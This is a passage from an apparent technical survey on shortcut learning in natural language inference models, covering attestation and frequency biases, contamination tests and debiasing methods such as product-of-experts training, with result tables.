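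DeBERTa, trained on MNLI, answered "neutral" to all 188 items. By this standard, BART got none right and RoBERTa got five. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite also answered "neutral" every time when simply asked for a label. It got 21.8% right when told to consider what a speaker would imply by the phrasing, and 100% when given the M-heuristic with the two sentences about Larry as examples. The last result shows that the model can apply the heuristic when told to, but Butnaru and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this ability the model already had and how much came from the prompt.

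The expected labels come from linguistic theory rather than annotators, and the human data that Butnaru and colleagues cite only partially support them. In earlier experiments by Wolff, people who saw an indirect event chose the longer form about 85% of the time and the shorter one about 5%. For direct events, they chose the shorter form about 58% of the time and the longer one about 38%. If both kinds of event were equally common, there would be about a 31% chance that an event described with the longer form was direct, so "neutral" is a reasonable label.

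DeBERTa's answer never changes when one form is switched for the other. Under the labels that Butnaru and colleagues expect, each switch changes the correct label, so DeBERTa's TCE is 0, the worst possible score. If "neutral" is correct for every item, the switches preserve the label, and the same answers give a DCE of 0, the best possible score. Deciding which labels are correct would require human judgements of the 188 items, which Butnaru and colleagues did not collect.

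## Tests of large language models that are prompted rather than trained on the task

Butnaru and colleagues only prompted Gemini Flash-Lite, whereas DeBERTa had first been trained on the task using MNLI. This affects where a shortcut can come from. MNLI gave DeBERTa hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, enough to learn to associate "not" with contradiction. A prompted model may get only a few labelled examples in its instructions, or none. Most of its tendencies come from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text.

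Pretraining also teaches a model many facts, which can act as a cue that annotators did not introduce. When asked whether some premise entails "Google owns YouTube", a model may answer yes just because it learned this fact in pretraining. Researchers call this *attestation bias*, the tendency to favour hypotheses that the training text supports, regardless of the premise.

In the mediation graph, let A be 1 if the model labels the hypothesis true when given no premise, G be 1 if the gold label is entailment, and Y be 1 if the model predicts entailment. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise does not depend on whether anyone believes it, so the graph has no arrow from A to G, and any effect of A on Y is an error. The same is true of the "!!" that Joshi and colleagues added to MNLI.

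### Random premises

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this effect in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and PaLM-540B. They used the Levy/Holt dataset, which consists of pairs of sentences that mention the same two things and differ only in the relation between them. In the part they used, entailment holds in one direction only. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse does not hold, because a company can come to own another without buying it.

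The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the relation in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They treated every altered pair as a non-entailment, so every "entailment" answer counted as an error.

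GPT-3.5 made this error on 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had called true and on 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. For GPT-3.5 the difference is

E(Y | A=1, G=0) − E(Y | A=0, G=0) = 0.413 − 0.188 = 0.225.

This estimates a controlled direct effect, because the label is non-entailment for every pair.

The estimate assumes that random premises never entail the hypothesis, but McKenna and colleagues found that 9.6% of them did. If half of the hypotheses were familiar and all the accidental entailments fell among them, "entailment" would be the correct answer for 19.2% of the familiar pairs, which could explain most of the gap. That case is extreme, but some concentration is plausible, because broad statements, such as that a person has some connection with a place, are easy to know and also follow from many premises. The researchers observed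 familiarity but did not assign it, so familiar and unfamiliar hypotheses may also differ in other ways, such as how broad they are.

The prompt's wording also seems unlikely to explain the error. It had the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]", which in elementary logic is true whenever the hypothesis is true. But the prompt included four worked examples, one of which marked "If Google owns Youtube, then Google bought Youtube" as neutral, although Google did buy it. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two error rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

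### Changing the names

McKenna and colleagues also changed familiarity directly, by replacing the names in both sentences. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment survives if Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples instead. The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model recognized:

| Names used | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
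| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5 lost 37 points with common names, so its answer changed on at least 37% of the entailed pairs even though their labels stayed the same. Some of this loss may occur because the new sentences seem implausible rather than unfamiliar, since a model may know enough about Helsinki to doubt that the city exports apples. Placeholders avoid this problem, and with them LLaMA lost only 1.5 points but PaLM lost 25.4.

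McKenna and colleagues tested how much the bias affects test scores by dividing the original pairs according to whether familiarity predicted the correct label. They measured performance on each group by AUC, which reflects how well a model's confidence separates entailments from other pairs, and rescaled it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the pairs where familiarity predicted the correct label and 10.8 on those where it predicted the wrong one.

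Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two parts. With placeholders, GPT-3.5 labeled only two of the hypotheses true, yet it scored 67.1 on the first part and 18.8 on the second. The parts must differ in some other way that affects the model.

### Rare premises and common hypotheses

One candidate shortcut is word frequency. Entailment often runs from a specific statement to a general one, as from sprinting to running, and general words tend to be more common. A model could therefore do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the premise uses rarer words than the hypothesis. Word frequency does not itself create entailment. Generality is a confounder because it influences both word frequency and the gold label.

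Using random premises also breaks this link. McKenna and colleagues compared word frequencies in Google's collection of digitized books, left out the third of the pairs with the most similar frequencies, and used placeholders to keep familiar facts from affecting the answers. LLaMA was 1.6 times more likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise was the rarer of the two than when the hypothesis was, GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times more likely, and PaLM 2.0 times.

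Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found a similar pattern in four newer models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason. The models' AUC was 8 to 14 points lower on pairs where frequency pointed to the wrong label. This comparison used the original premises, so difficulty could again explain part of the drop.

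Word frequency was also linked to generality in WordNet, a database of word meanings, where general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific verbs below them. Frequency is a weak cue in MNLI, however, because the verbs in entailed hypotheses were only about 5% more frequent than those in their premises.

### Training on invented facts

Asking a model to ignore what it knows had little effect, so Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried training instead in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. They extracted rules from news text, such as that being assassinated somewhere entails dying there, and filled them with random names. In one resulting example, the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London", but recalling facts about Jobs does not help a model recognize this.

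They trained the same four models on 11,000 such examples and repeated the random-premise test. For comparison, they also tried *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the worked examples show reasoning before each answer. The table gives the familiarity gap (the difference in the rate of "entailment" answers between familiar and unfamiliar hypotheses, in points) and the AUC on Levy/Holt pairs with common names swapped in:

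| Model | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, chain of thought | Gap, after training | AUC, standard prompt | AUC, chain of thought | AUC, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 | 67.3 | 76.7 |

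Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap but lowered every model's AUC, so it reduced the influence of familiarity without making the models better at recognizing entailment. Training both narrowed the gap and raised AUC.

But the training may have strengthened the frequency bias. The random names removed familiar facts but left the verbs unchanged, and in these training data the verbs of entailed hypotheses were nearly six times as frequent as those of their premises. When Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested models trained on this kind of data, Mistral's AUC rose from 65.3 to 83.6 on pairs where the frequency bias favored the correct answer, but only from 57.2 to 58.8 on the rest. The other three models also gained mainly on the first group.

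*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the bias instead. Its method has a model rewrite the premise into several versions that it accepts as true, judge the corresponding entailment for each version, and combine the answers.

All of these attempts used models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the gap in current leading models remains open.

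### Plausible conclusions in syllogisms

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews decades of experiments in which people accepted invalid arguments because they found the conclusion plausible, and more recent ones in which language models made the same mistake. Many of these experiments use syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

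Models that reason more accurately seem to be less biased by a conclusion's plausibility. Across the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), accuracy and bias had a rank correlation of −0.57. Writing out the reasoning does not always prevent the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was told to ignore plausibility and reasoned step by step, but still accepted "No birds are cows" from premises that do not support it.

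A 2026 competition, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), used 960 syllogisms balanced for both validity and believability. This balance lets researchers measure the direct effect of belief for both valid and invalid syllogisms, whereas tests with random premises cover only non-entailment. The organizers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the belief effect, so a CE of 1 lowers the score by 41%.

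### Deep and surface structure

In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to compare a model's reliance on meaning with its reliance on wording in general, rather than on a particular cue such as familiarity or word frequency. They call the meaning that determines the answer *deep structure* and the form of the question *surface structure*. They call the effect of meaning direct and the effect of wording indirect, which is confusing for readers used to treating the gold label as the mediator.

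Since nobody can change the meaning without changing the wording, Han and colleagues compare two similar edits. In "What is 50 times 20?", hiding "50" changes both the meaning and the wording, while hiding "is" changes only the wording. They start from questions the model has answered correctly and calculate

ADCE = (share of answers that change after the first kind of edit) − (share that change after the second kind).

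ADCE stands for "approximated direct causal effect". The second share alone is the approximated indirect effect, or AICE. In an entailment task, the two shares correspond to the TCE and DCE of the natural-logic studies, and subtracting one from the other raises the same problems. Starting from correct answers at least avoids crediting a model for being wrong both times.

Han and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. The five tasks were multiplication, school mathematics, unscrambling words, commonsense questions and Analytic Entailment. Analytic Entailment is a form of NLI, but it has only 70 items and two labels, and the study did not include SNLI or MNLI.

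ADCE was positive for most models and rose with accuracy. The GPT and Claude models relied more on meaning than on wording. The open models were more sensitive to wording, though the larger ones were less so. Llama-3-8B had a negative ADCE on Analytic Entailment, but it became positive after the model was trained on that task.

For a task with two labels, ADCE turns out to be accuracy in another form. Suppose a model is right on a share p of the label-changing edits and a share q of the label-preserving ones. Its answers then change in p of the first group and 1 − q of the second, so

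ADCE = p − (1 − q) = p + q − 1.

ADCE is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. It is therefore almost certain to be closely related to accuracy on Analytic Entailment, and this relation does not separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. Llama-3-8B's negative value means it did worse than guessing on the edited items, but this could easily be chance. If it had answered 60% of the 70 items correctly (an assumed figure), the result would rest on 42 items, with a margin of error of at least 15 points.

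Some of the edits also change more than the wording. One item infers that a tabletop is rectangular from the fact that it is square. The version meant to preserve its deep structure is "The tabletop is square and large. So, the tabletop is large." The label is still entailment, but the inference is different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had an advantage over the other models tested, because it wrote the edits for this task and the researchers accepted only edits that it answered as intended.

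### Has the model seen the test?

SNLI and MNLI have been online for years, so a model's pretraining text may include test pairs and their answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*. A model that had memorized the answers could score well without understanding the pairs or relying on cues.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked whether test examples had appeared in the training data. They trained two Llama-style models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so that they could search the training text. They marked test examples that shared sequences of eight tokens with that text, then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the unmarked examples. The two accuracies were virtually the same for SNLI, MNLI and HANS. The smaller model never rose above chance on these three tests, so only the larger model's results are very informative. Many of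 the matches were probably in the premises, which come from public sources and do not reveal the answer.

The most recent evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who damaged the sentences, for example by deleting every noun. A model might still get such a pair right because it remembers the original, or because a cue such as "not" has survived. They tested eight large language models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, two sizes of OLMo 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that remains:

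R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance).

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on a three-label task has an R of 47. On inputs without nouns, the seven models that answered directly had an R of 36 to 70 on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 on the more difficult ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, with an R of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

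Memorization does not seem to explain the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of an earlier OLMo model and found the premises of 21% of MNLI pairs and 72% of pairs in the first part of ANLI. They made 80 comparisons between pairs with and without a matching premise. Seven showed statistically significant differences, about three more than expected by chance, and these differences went in both directions.

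The same study also used 368 new pairs, most of them built from Wikipedia text written after August 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote some hypotheses in the style of MNLI and others under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (R of 50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested retained less on the MNLI-style pairs (42 to 59) than on the others (62 to 74).

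The reversal is much easier to explain by cues in the small words than by memorization. The models may still have memorized MNLI itself, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say they cannot rule this out for the models whose training data are secret.

Models can also use their knowledge of a subject to make up for missing text. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with all the evidence removed. Attestation bias also comes from relying on prior knowledge, but on these questions that knowledge usually agrees with the correct answer.

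Results on damaged sentences, like those on the one-word inputs of Gardner and colleagues, may not apply to complete sentences. On the intact new pairs, the eight models scored 98% to 100% in the MNLI style and 93% to 98% without the cues. Each model scored only 1 to 5 points higher with the cues, and the hypotheses without them were also longer.

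## Removing shortcuts by changing the data or the training

Another way to test whether a shortcut causes errors is to weaken it and see which answers change. If a model wrongly accepts many hypotheses because they repeat the premise's words, a version that relies less on this overlap should reject more of them and do about as well as before on other pairs. Researchers designed most of the methods below to improve models rather than to test causes, but they usually report accuracy on both an ordinary test set and a challenge set such as HANS, where every hypothesis repeats the premise's words. Each method therefore also serves as a rough experiment on the cue's direct effect.

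### Models that see only the cue

Most of these methods begin with a *cue-only model*, a weak classifier that measures how well the cue alone predicts the label of each training example. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a linear one for word overlap. Its five inputs include the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. For cues in the hypothesis, such as negation words, the usual choice is a classifier that receives only the hypothesis.

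Both designs require someone to know the cue in advance. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) instead used models too weak to learn much besides shortcuts, namely a BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs and the two-layer BERT-Tiny. This treats anything a weak model can learn as a shortcut, but a weak model may well learn that "asleep" contradicts "awake", which is a fact about meaning rather than a shortcut.

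To compare the methods, we can use an invented example in which 80% of the training pairs with complete overlap are entailments, 10% are neutral and 10% are contradictions. The cue-only model then gives every such pair the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Below, b is the probability this model gives to a pair's gold label.

### Reweighting examples

The simplest use of b is to give less weight, when training the main model, to examples whose label the cue already predicts. Clark and colleagues multiply each example's training loss by 1 − b. In the invented example, an entailed pair gets a weight of 0.2 and a neutral pair gets 0.9. Out of 100 pairs, the 80 entailments have a total weight of 16 and the other two labels have 9 each, so entailment's share of the weight falls from 80% to 47%.

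*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) squares the weight, a method called debiased focal loss. Entailment's share then drops to 16%, well below a third, so a model that saw only the overlap would learn to treat it as evidence against entailment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022) weights each example by 1/b, which gives every label a share of exactly one third.

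Reweighting fails when no examples go against the cue. Clark and colleagues added a digit to the start of each MNLI hypothesis that almost always ruled out one wrong label without revealing the right one. The cue-only model gave the gold label a probability of about 50% on nearly every pair, so the pairs received nearly equal weights. On a test set with random digits, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while a model trained with random digits reached 78.9%.

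### Product of experts

In *product-of-experts* training, the main model and the cue-only model answer together. For each label, one multiplies their probabilities and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

where p and b here stand for the two models' probabilities for all three labels. The training loss depends on p̂, but only the main model learns from it, and at test time the main model answers alone.

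| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cue-only model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Training raises the main model's score for the gold label in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability that the two models together give that label. If the gold label is entailment, the gap is 0.11, compared with 0.50 if the main model had answered alone. If the gold label is neutral, it is 0.93 instead of 0.70. The main model therefore learns much more from an exception to the cue than from a pair that fits it. If overlap were the only evidence, the cue-only model would already supply the right probabilities, and the main model would do best by giving each label a probability of one third, so the cue would have no direct effect on its prediction.

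Clark and colleagues derive the method from an assumption, which is that once the label is known, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. It follows that

P(label | text) ∝ P(label | rest) × P(label | cue) / P(label).

The labels in MNLI are about equally common, so the last factor drops out, and the main model estimates P(label | rest). The assumption holds for a digit planted according to the label but fails for a negation word. If the premise is "A man is sleeping", the hypothesis is the same sentence with or without "not", and the label is contradiction, then the hypothesis must contain "not".

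A planted digit also makes it possible to measure the direct effect, because the digit has no influence on the gold label. In another of Clark and colleagues' experiments, the digit matched the label in 80% of training pairs. They tested a recurrent network on pairs where it matched equally often and on pairs where it was random, and so matched a third of the time. Two accuracies are enough to work out how often the model was right when the digit pointed to the correct label and when it pointed to a wrong one, assuming that these two rates are the same in both tests:

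| Training | Accuracy, 80% match | Accuracy, random digit | Implied, digit right | Implied, digit wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 69.4% | 93.8% | 57.1% | 36.7 |
| Reweighting | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.9% | 70.2% | 15.6 |
| Product of experts | 81.3% | 76.3% | 83.5% | 72.7% | 10.8 |
| Product with learned trust | 77.7% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 1.9 |

The last row shows a variant that Clark and colleagues call "learned-mixin +H". It multiplies log b by a number that the main model computes for each example, based on how reliable the cue-only model is there, and adds a penalty to keep that number from falling to zero, which would cancel the cue-only model's contribution. The variant removes nearly all of the direct effect, but Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, which inflates the result.

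The plain product can also overcorrect. In a third version of the experiment, the main model could see a marker at the end of the hypothesis when the digit was random. On those pairs, it gave the label indicated by the digit an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for a model that ignored the digit. It had learned to cancel the cue-only model's contribution, so when used alone, it favored the other labels. The variant with learned trust but no penalty gave the indicated label 34.5%.

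### Confidence regularization

Product-of-experts training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced most of this loss on MNLI to the examples that the cue-only model solves, because the main model learns so little from them. Adding the cue-only model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI, but it also brought back the failures on HANS.

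Their alternative, *confidence regularization*, keeps every example but teaches the model to be less sure when the cue points to the right answer. They first train a "teacher", an ordinary model of the same design, and record its probability p_j for each label j. They then soften these probabilities according to b:

S_j = p_j^(1−b) / Σ_k p_k^(1−b).

A second model learns to reproduce the softened probabilities instead of the gold labels. Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 to the gold label and 0.05 to each of the others. For an entailed pair in the invented example, where b is 0.8, the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. For a neutral pair, where b is 0.1, the target for the gold label is 0.87. Softening preserves the teacher's ranking of the labels, so the second model is never trained to reverse it.

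One can now put the methods on a common scale by asking how likely entailment would seem to a model that could see only the complete overlap:

| Training | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% |
| Weight 1 − b | 47% |
| Confidence regularization | 39% |
| Weight 1/b | 33% |
| Product of experts | 33% |
| Weight (1 − b)² | 16% |

At 33%, overlap alone has no influence. These figures depend on the invented 80/10/10 split, and a real model also sees the rest of the text, but they show that the methods have different targets.

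With BERT, confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left accuracy on MNLI unchanged. Utama and colleagues also ran a control in which the second model learned from the teacher's unsoftened probabilities. This version received no information about overlap and still reached 64.4%. About two fifths of the gain therefore came from learning from the teacher's probabilities and is not evidence about the shortcut.

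### Debiasing masks

Meissner and colleagues switch off some of a trained BERT model's weights and leave the rest unchanged. They give every weight a score and train only the scores, using a loss that reduces the influence of examples their weak model gets right. They then set every weight with a low score to zero. The resulting *debiasing mask* can be applied or removed at will. The idea is that certain weights carry the direct path from cue to prediction and that the model can do without them.

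They tested the masks on MNLI, on HANS, and on entailed MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word, where a shortcut from negation to contradiction would lead to errors:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Negated entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no mask | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Mask trained without a weak model | 83.2% | 64.2% | 77.9% |
| Mask, BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 81.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |
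| Mask, BERT-Tiny | 82.2% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Mask, hypothesis-only model | 82.9% | 64.3% | 79.0% |

Here too, a control with no information about the cue accounts for part of the gain on HANS. The mask based on a hypothesis-only model does no better on HANS than this control, but it is the only one that improves results on negated entailments, by half a point. This fits the idea that each mask acts on the cues its weak model has learned. The other two masks improve results on HANS but worsen them on negated entailments.

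### Interpolated learning

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the network's internal representation during training. A small BERT model first sorts the training data. The examples it gets right form the majority, and those it gets wrong form the minority. Whenever the main model then trains on a majority example, its representation is blended with that of a random minority example with the same label:

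z = (1 − λ) × (majority representation) + λ × (minority representation),

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. Because the labels match, the target stays the same. The cue makes up a smaller part of the blend, so the final layer gains less by relying on it. Blending in examples with a different label worked less well, and so did blending majority examples into minority ones.

With BERT, this raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by only 0.3 points. It also helped larger models such as RoBERTa-large, which rose from 74.7% to 80.1%, and the three-billion-parameter T5, which rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. Korakakis and colleagues also tested the method on a planted cue, a label at the start of each hypothesis. This was the gold label with probability 0.8 in training and random in the test. Ordinary training reached 55.9% and interpolation 72.9%, so the method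 reduces the direct effect of a cue unrelated to meaning.

Several groups have applied the same methods to BERT-base, with somewhat different cue-only models and settings:

| Method | Study | MNLI, before → after | HANS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Reweighting | Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues | 84.8 → 84.8 | 65.6 → 67.0 |
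| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues | 84.8 → 84.2 | 65.6 → 69.9 |
| Product of experts | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 83.8 | 62.4 → 69.7 |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 84.7 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Confidence regularization | Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues | 84.8 → 85.1 | 65.6 → 66.3 |
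| Confidence regularization | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.7 | 62.4 → 71.9 |
| Interpolated learning | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 |

Product-of-experts training raises HANS scores by 4 to 8 points every time. Confidence regularization raises them by less than 1 point to more than 9, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the cue-only model or other details. Scores also vary from run to run. Utama and colleagues trained each model five times, and the standard deviation for product of experts was 2.6 points.

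### Balancing and editing the data

Another approach changes the training examples and leaves the training procedure alone. *Subsampling* discards examples until every label is equally common among pairs with the cue and equally common among pairs without it. Discarding examples beyond that point can lower accuracy. Korakakis and colleagues deleted every MNLI training pair that had high overlap and was labeled entailment, or had a negated hypothesis and was labeled contradiction. Ordinary training on the remaining pairs gave 54.3% on HANS, compared with 62.4% from the full data, and only 58.9% on MNLI. A likely reason is that high overlap never occurred with entailment in the remaining pairs, so the deletion had replaced one shortcut with its opposite.

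Adding examples avoids this waste. Román Jaimes took SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain the two-word phrases most typical of a label, such as "nobody is", and had GPT-5-mini change a few words of the premise so that the label changed. One edit moved two boys on a trampoline indoors, which changed the label of "The boys are outside" from entailment to contradiction. The hypothesis stays the same, so each phrase now appears with two conflicting labels, and the share of contradictions among pairs with "nobody is" falls from 100% to 50%. The method kept only the edits that two language models both accepted.

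He then continued the training of ELECTRA-small in two ways. One used only the original pairs and their edited partners, 29,262 in all. The other added an equal number of random SNLI pairs, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. Consistency is the share of test items on which the model labels both the original and the edited pair correctly:

| Training | SNLI | Original and edited pairs | Consistency |
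|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edited data only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Edited data plus fresh SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The first row implies that the ordinary model got exactly one of the two pairs right in about 36% of cases and both wrong in almost none. A model that kept its answer when the premise changed would produce this pattern, so the errors look like reliance on the hypothesis. After training on the mixture, the share of cases with exactly one pair right is 19%.

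Román Jaimes attributes the 5-point loss on SNLI to forgetting, but the mix of labels probably also contributed. The edits turn neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions and never produce neutral ones, so only a sixth of the edited data is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model trained on the edited data may learn that "neutral" is rarely right, which would hurt it on SNLI but help it on the 936 test pairs, which have the same label mix as the edited data. The same models also wrote and checked both the training and the test edits, so some of the gain may come from the trained model learning their style.

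### A planted "!!" compared with overlap and negation

Balancing should work best on cues unrelated to meaning. Joshi and colleagues tested this by comparing overlap and negation, which often help determine the gold label, with "!!", which they had added to MNLI. A quarter of the examples contained "!!", and 90% of those were neutral.

For each cue, they divided the pairs into two groups and subsampled them so that all labels were equally common in each group. For "!!", the groups were pairs with and without it. For overlap, they were pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise and pairs in which less than 20% do. They trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. Accuracy was similar on both groups for "!!" but differed widely for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did especially badly on low-overlap entailment pairs, even though overlap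 did not predict the label in their training data.

The mediation graph explains the contrast. The only path from "!!" is a direct one created by its association with "neutral", and balancing removes that association. Overlap also helps determine the gold label, so pairs with high and low overlap require different knowledge, as in Joshi and colleagues' examples of synonyms and Canadian geography. Balancing the labels does not teach a model that knowledge. However, the test is harsh because the models had seen no low-overlap pairs. Their failure does not necessarily mean that a model trained on balanced data from both groups would still use overlap as a shortcut.

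Joshi and colleagues then tried to erase the cues from the representations of RoBERTa-large models trained on balanced data. They used *iterative null-space projection*, which trains a linear classifier to detect the cue from the representation, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no linear classifier can find the cue. Erasing "!!" made no significant difference to accuracy on the NLI task. Overlap became hard to detect after about 300 rounds, and at that point accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply. When they erased negation, accuracy held up longer and then dropped suddenly.

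Erasure blocks the direct path, but it also blocks part of the indirect path, because a model needs to know whether "not" is present to work out the correct label. *DBR* (2025) proposes a training method with the same problem. It masks the words it identifies as shortcuts and trains the model to make similar predictions with and without them. This is appropriate for "!!" but not for negation words, which can change the correct label.

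Still, part of the drop with overlap may come from losing unrelated information. RoBERTa-large represents each pair by 1,024 numbers, so if each round removes one direction, 300 rounds remove nearly a third of the dimensions.

Methods that leave the representation alone do not seem to erase necessary cues. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a classifier can recover a cue from the representation, using a *compression* score that is higher when the cue is easier to recover:

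| Training | "!!" | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Subsampling made "!!" much harder to recover, but no method did this for overlap or negation. Korakakis and colleagues also found overlap easier to recover after product-of-experts training (3.9, compared with 2.9 for ordinary training). However, their figures for that method match those for another method in every column, which suggests a copying error. Interpolation gave an overlap score of 2.7, too close to 2.9 to count as a change.

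A toy task shows why a good model keeps such a cue. Joshi and colleagues generated sequences of ten numbers. In one version, the label was 1 if the first two numbers were identical, and a 2 in the sequence was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed the label. They varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label in training. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to recover from the trained network as the correlation weakened. When the 2 reversed the label, it remained easy to recover even with no correlation, because the network needed it to answer correctly. A cue's presence in the representation is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

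### Three explanations for a higher score on HANS

When training against a cue raises accuracy on HANS, the model may rely less on word overlap, be less likely to answer "entailment" in general, or have learned some grammar. Joshi and colleagues favour the last explanation for necessary cues, because balancing gives rare constructions more weight, which helps the model learn them.

Accuracy by label offers a partial check. If the model has learned to tell entailments from non-entailments, the two groups should receive more clearly different answers. Signal detection theory measures this with

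d′ = z(share of entailments answered "entailment") − z(share of non-entailments answered "entailment"),

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A model that merely becomes more reluctant to answer "entailment" lowers both terms and keeps the same d′. The table applies this to product-of-experts training, using the HANS results of Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues. The last row uses those of Utama and colleagues on PAWS, a set of question pairs with nearly the same words, where the task is to say whether the two questions mean the same:

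| Test pairs | Correct on entailments or paraphrases | Correct on the others | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 97.5% → 94.7% | 71.0% → 75.7% | 2.5 → 2.3 |
| HANS, subsequence | 99.5% → 98.9% | 10.6% → 13.8% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| HANS, constituent | 99.8% → 99.1% | 14.8% → 37.0% | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| PAWS | 96.9% → 71.0% | 9.8% → 49.9% | 0.6 → 0.6 |

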